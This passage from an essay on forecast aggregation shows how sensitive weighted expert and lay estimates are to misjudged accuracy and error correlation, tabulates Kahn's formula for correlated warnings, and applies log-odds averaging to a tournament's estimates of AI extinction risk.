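Nobody knows *s*, *t*, *r* or the likelihood ratio of a warning, so the values in the formulas are guesses. But anyone can change them and see whether the result changes, so the formulas do more than make guesses look scientific.

When two people's estimates are combined, moderate mistakes about their accuracy do little harm. In the earlier example, the expert and layperson have independent errors of 10 and 20 points. Someone who thinks the layperson's errors are 15 points will give the expert 69% of the weight instead of 80%, and someone who thinks they are 30 points will give the expert 90%. In both cases, the typical error of the combined estimate rises from 8.9 points to only about 9.2 or 9.3. Bednarik and Schultze (2015), in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, similarly conclude that if one person's errors are 50% larger than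 the other's, weighting beats a plain average even when people misjudge the difference in ability by 50%.

Misjudging who is more accurate increases error far more. If the "expert" has errors of 20 points and the layperson has errors of 10, giving the expert 80% of the weight produces a typical error of 16 points, compared with 11.2 for a plain average. Without good evidence about who is better, equal weights are therefore safer than a confident guess.

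Correlations are harder to estimate than accuracy. The tournament had answers to 38 questions by 2025. If experts' and laypeople's errors on that many questions had a measured correlation of 0.5, the 95% interval would run from about 0.2 to 0.7. With error sizes of 10 for experts and 20 for laypeople, the best weight for the lay estimate could then be anywhere from 14% to −18%, so we couldn't tell whether to add the lay estimate or subtract it.

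*Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than 50 years of research, reports that few methods of combining forecasts beat a simple average, and that methods that ignored correlations did better than those that tried to allow for them. Claeskens and colleagues explain that errors in estimated weights add to the errors in the forecasts, so weights that are best in theory can do worse than equal ones. The problem grows with the number of forecasters. Bednarik and Schultze point out that combining two people's estimates requires only one weight, so weighting is more practical for a pair than for a large panel. For a panel, Larrick and Feiler recommend choosing about five people using whatever evidence of skill is available, such as one round of past results, and averaging their answers.

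Estimates of what a group's warnings are worth depend much more on the inputs. The table shows the results of Kahn's formula for a listener who starts at 10%.

| Likelihood ratio of one warning | One expert | Ten experts, correlation 0.5 | Ten experts, correlation 0.2 | Ten independent experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 14% | 19% | 32% | 87% |
| 2 | 18% | 28% | 57% | 99% |
| 4 | 31% | 58% | 94% | Over 99.9% |

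With correlations between 0.2 and 0.5, ten warnings justify anything from 19% to 94%. A listener who can't narrow down the inputs shouldn't claim to know where in that range the answer lies. But every figure is higher than 10%, so ignoring the warnings would be wrong under any of these assumptions. The listener would also learn more from finding out how independent the experts were than from hearing ten more.

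The same approach applies to the tournament's median estimates of extinction from AI (3% from experts and 0.38% from superforecasters). Averaging these in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) makes sense because a plain average of two small probabilities depends almost entirely on the larger one. Equal weights give about 1.1%. Giving the experts 80% of the weight produces 2%, and giving them 20% produces 0.6%, so a fourfold change in their share changes the answer by a factor of about 3.5. A shared bias, which nobody can yet measure, could change the answer by far more.
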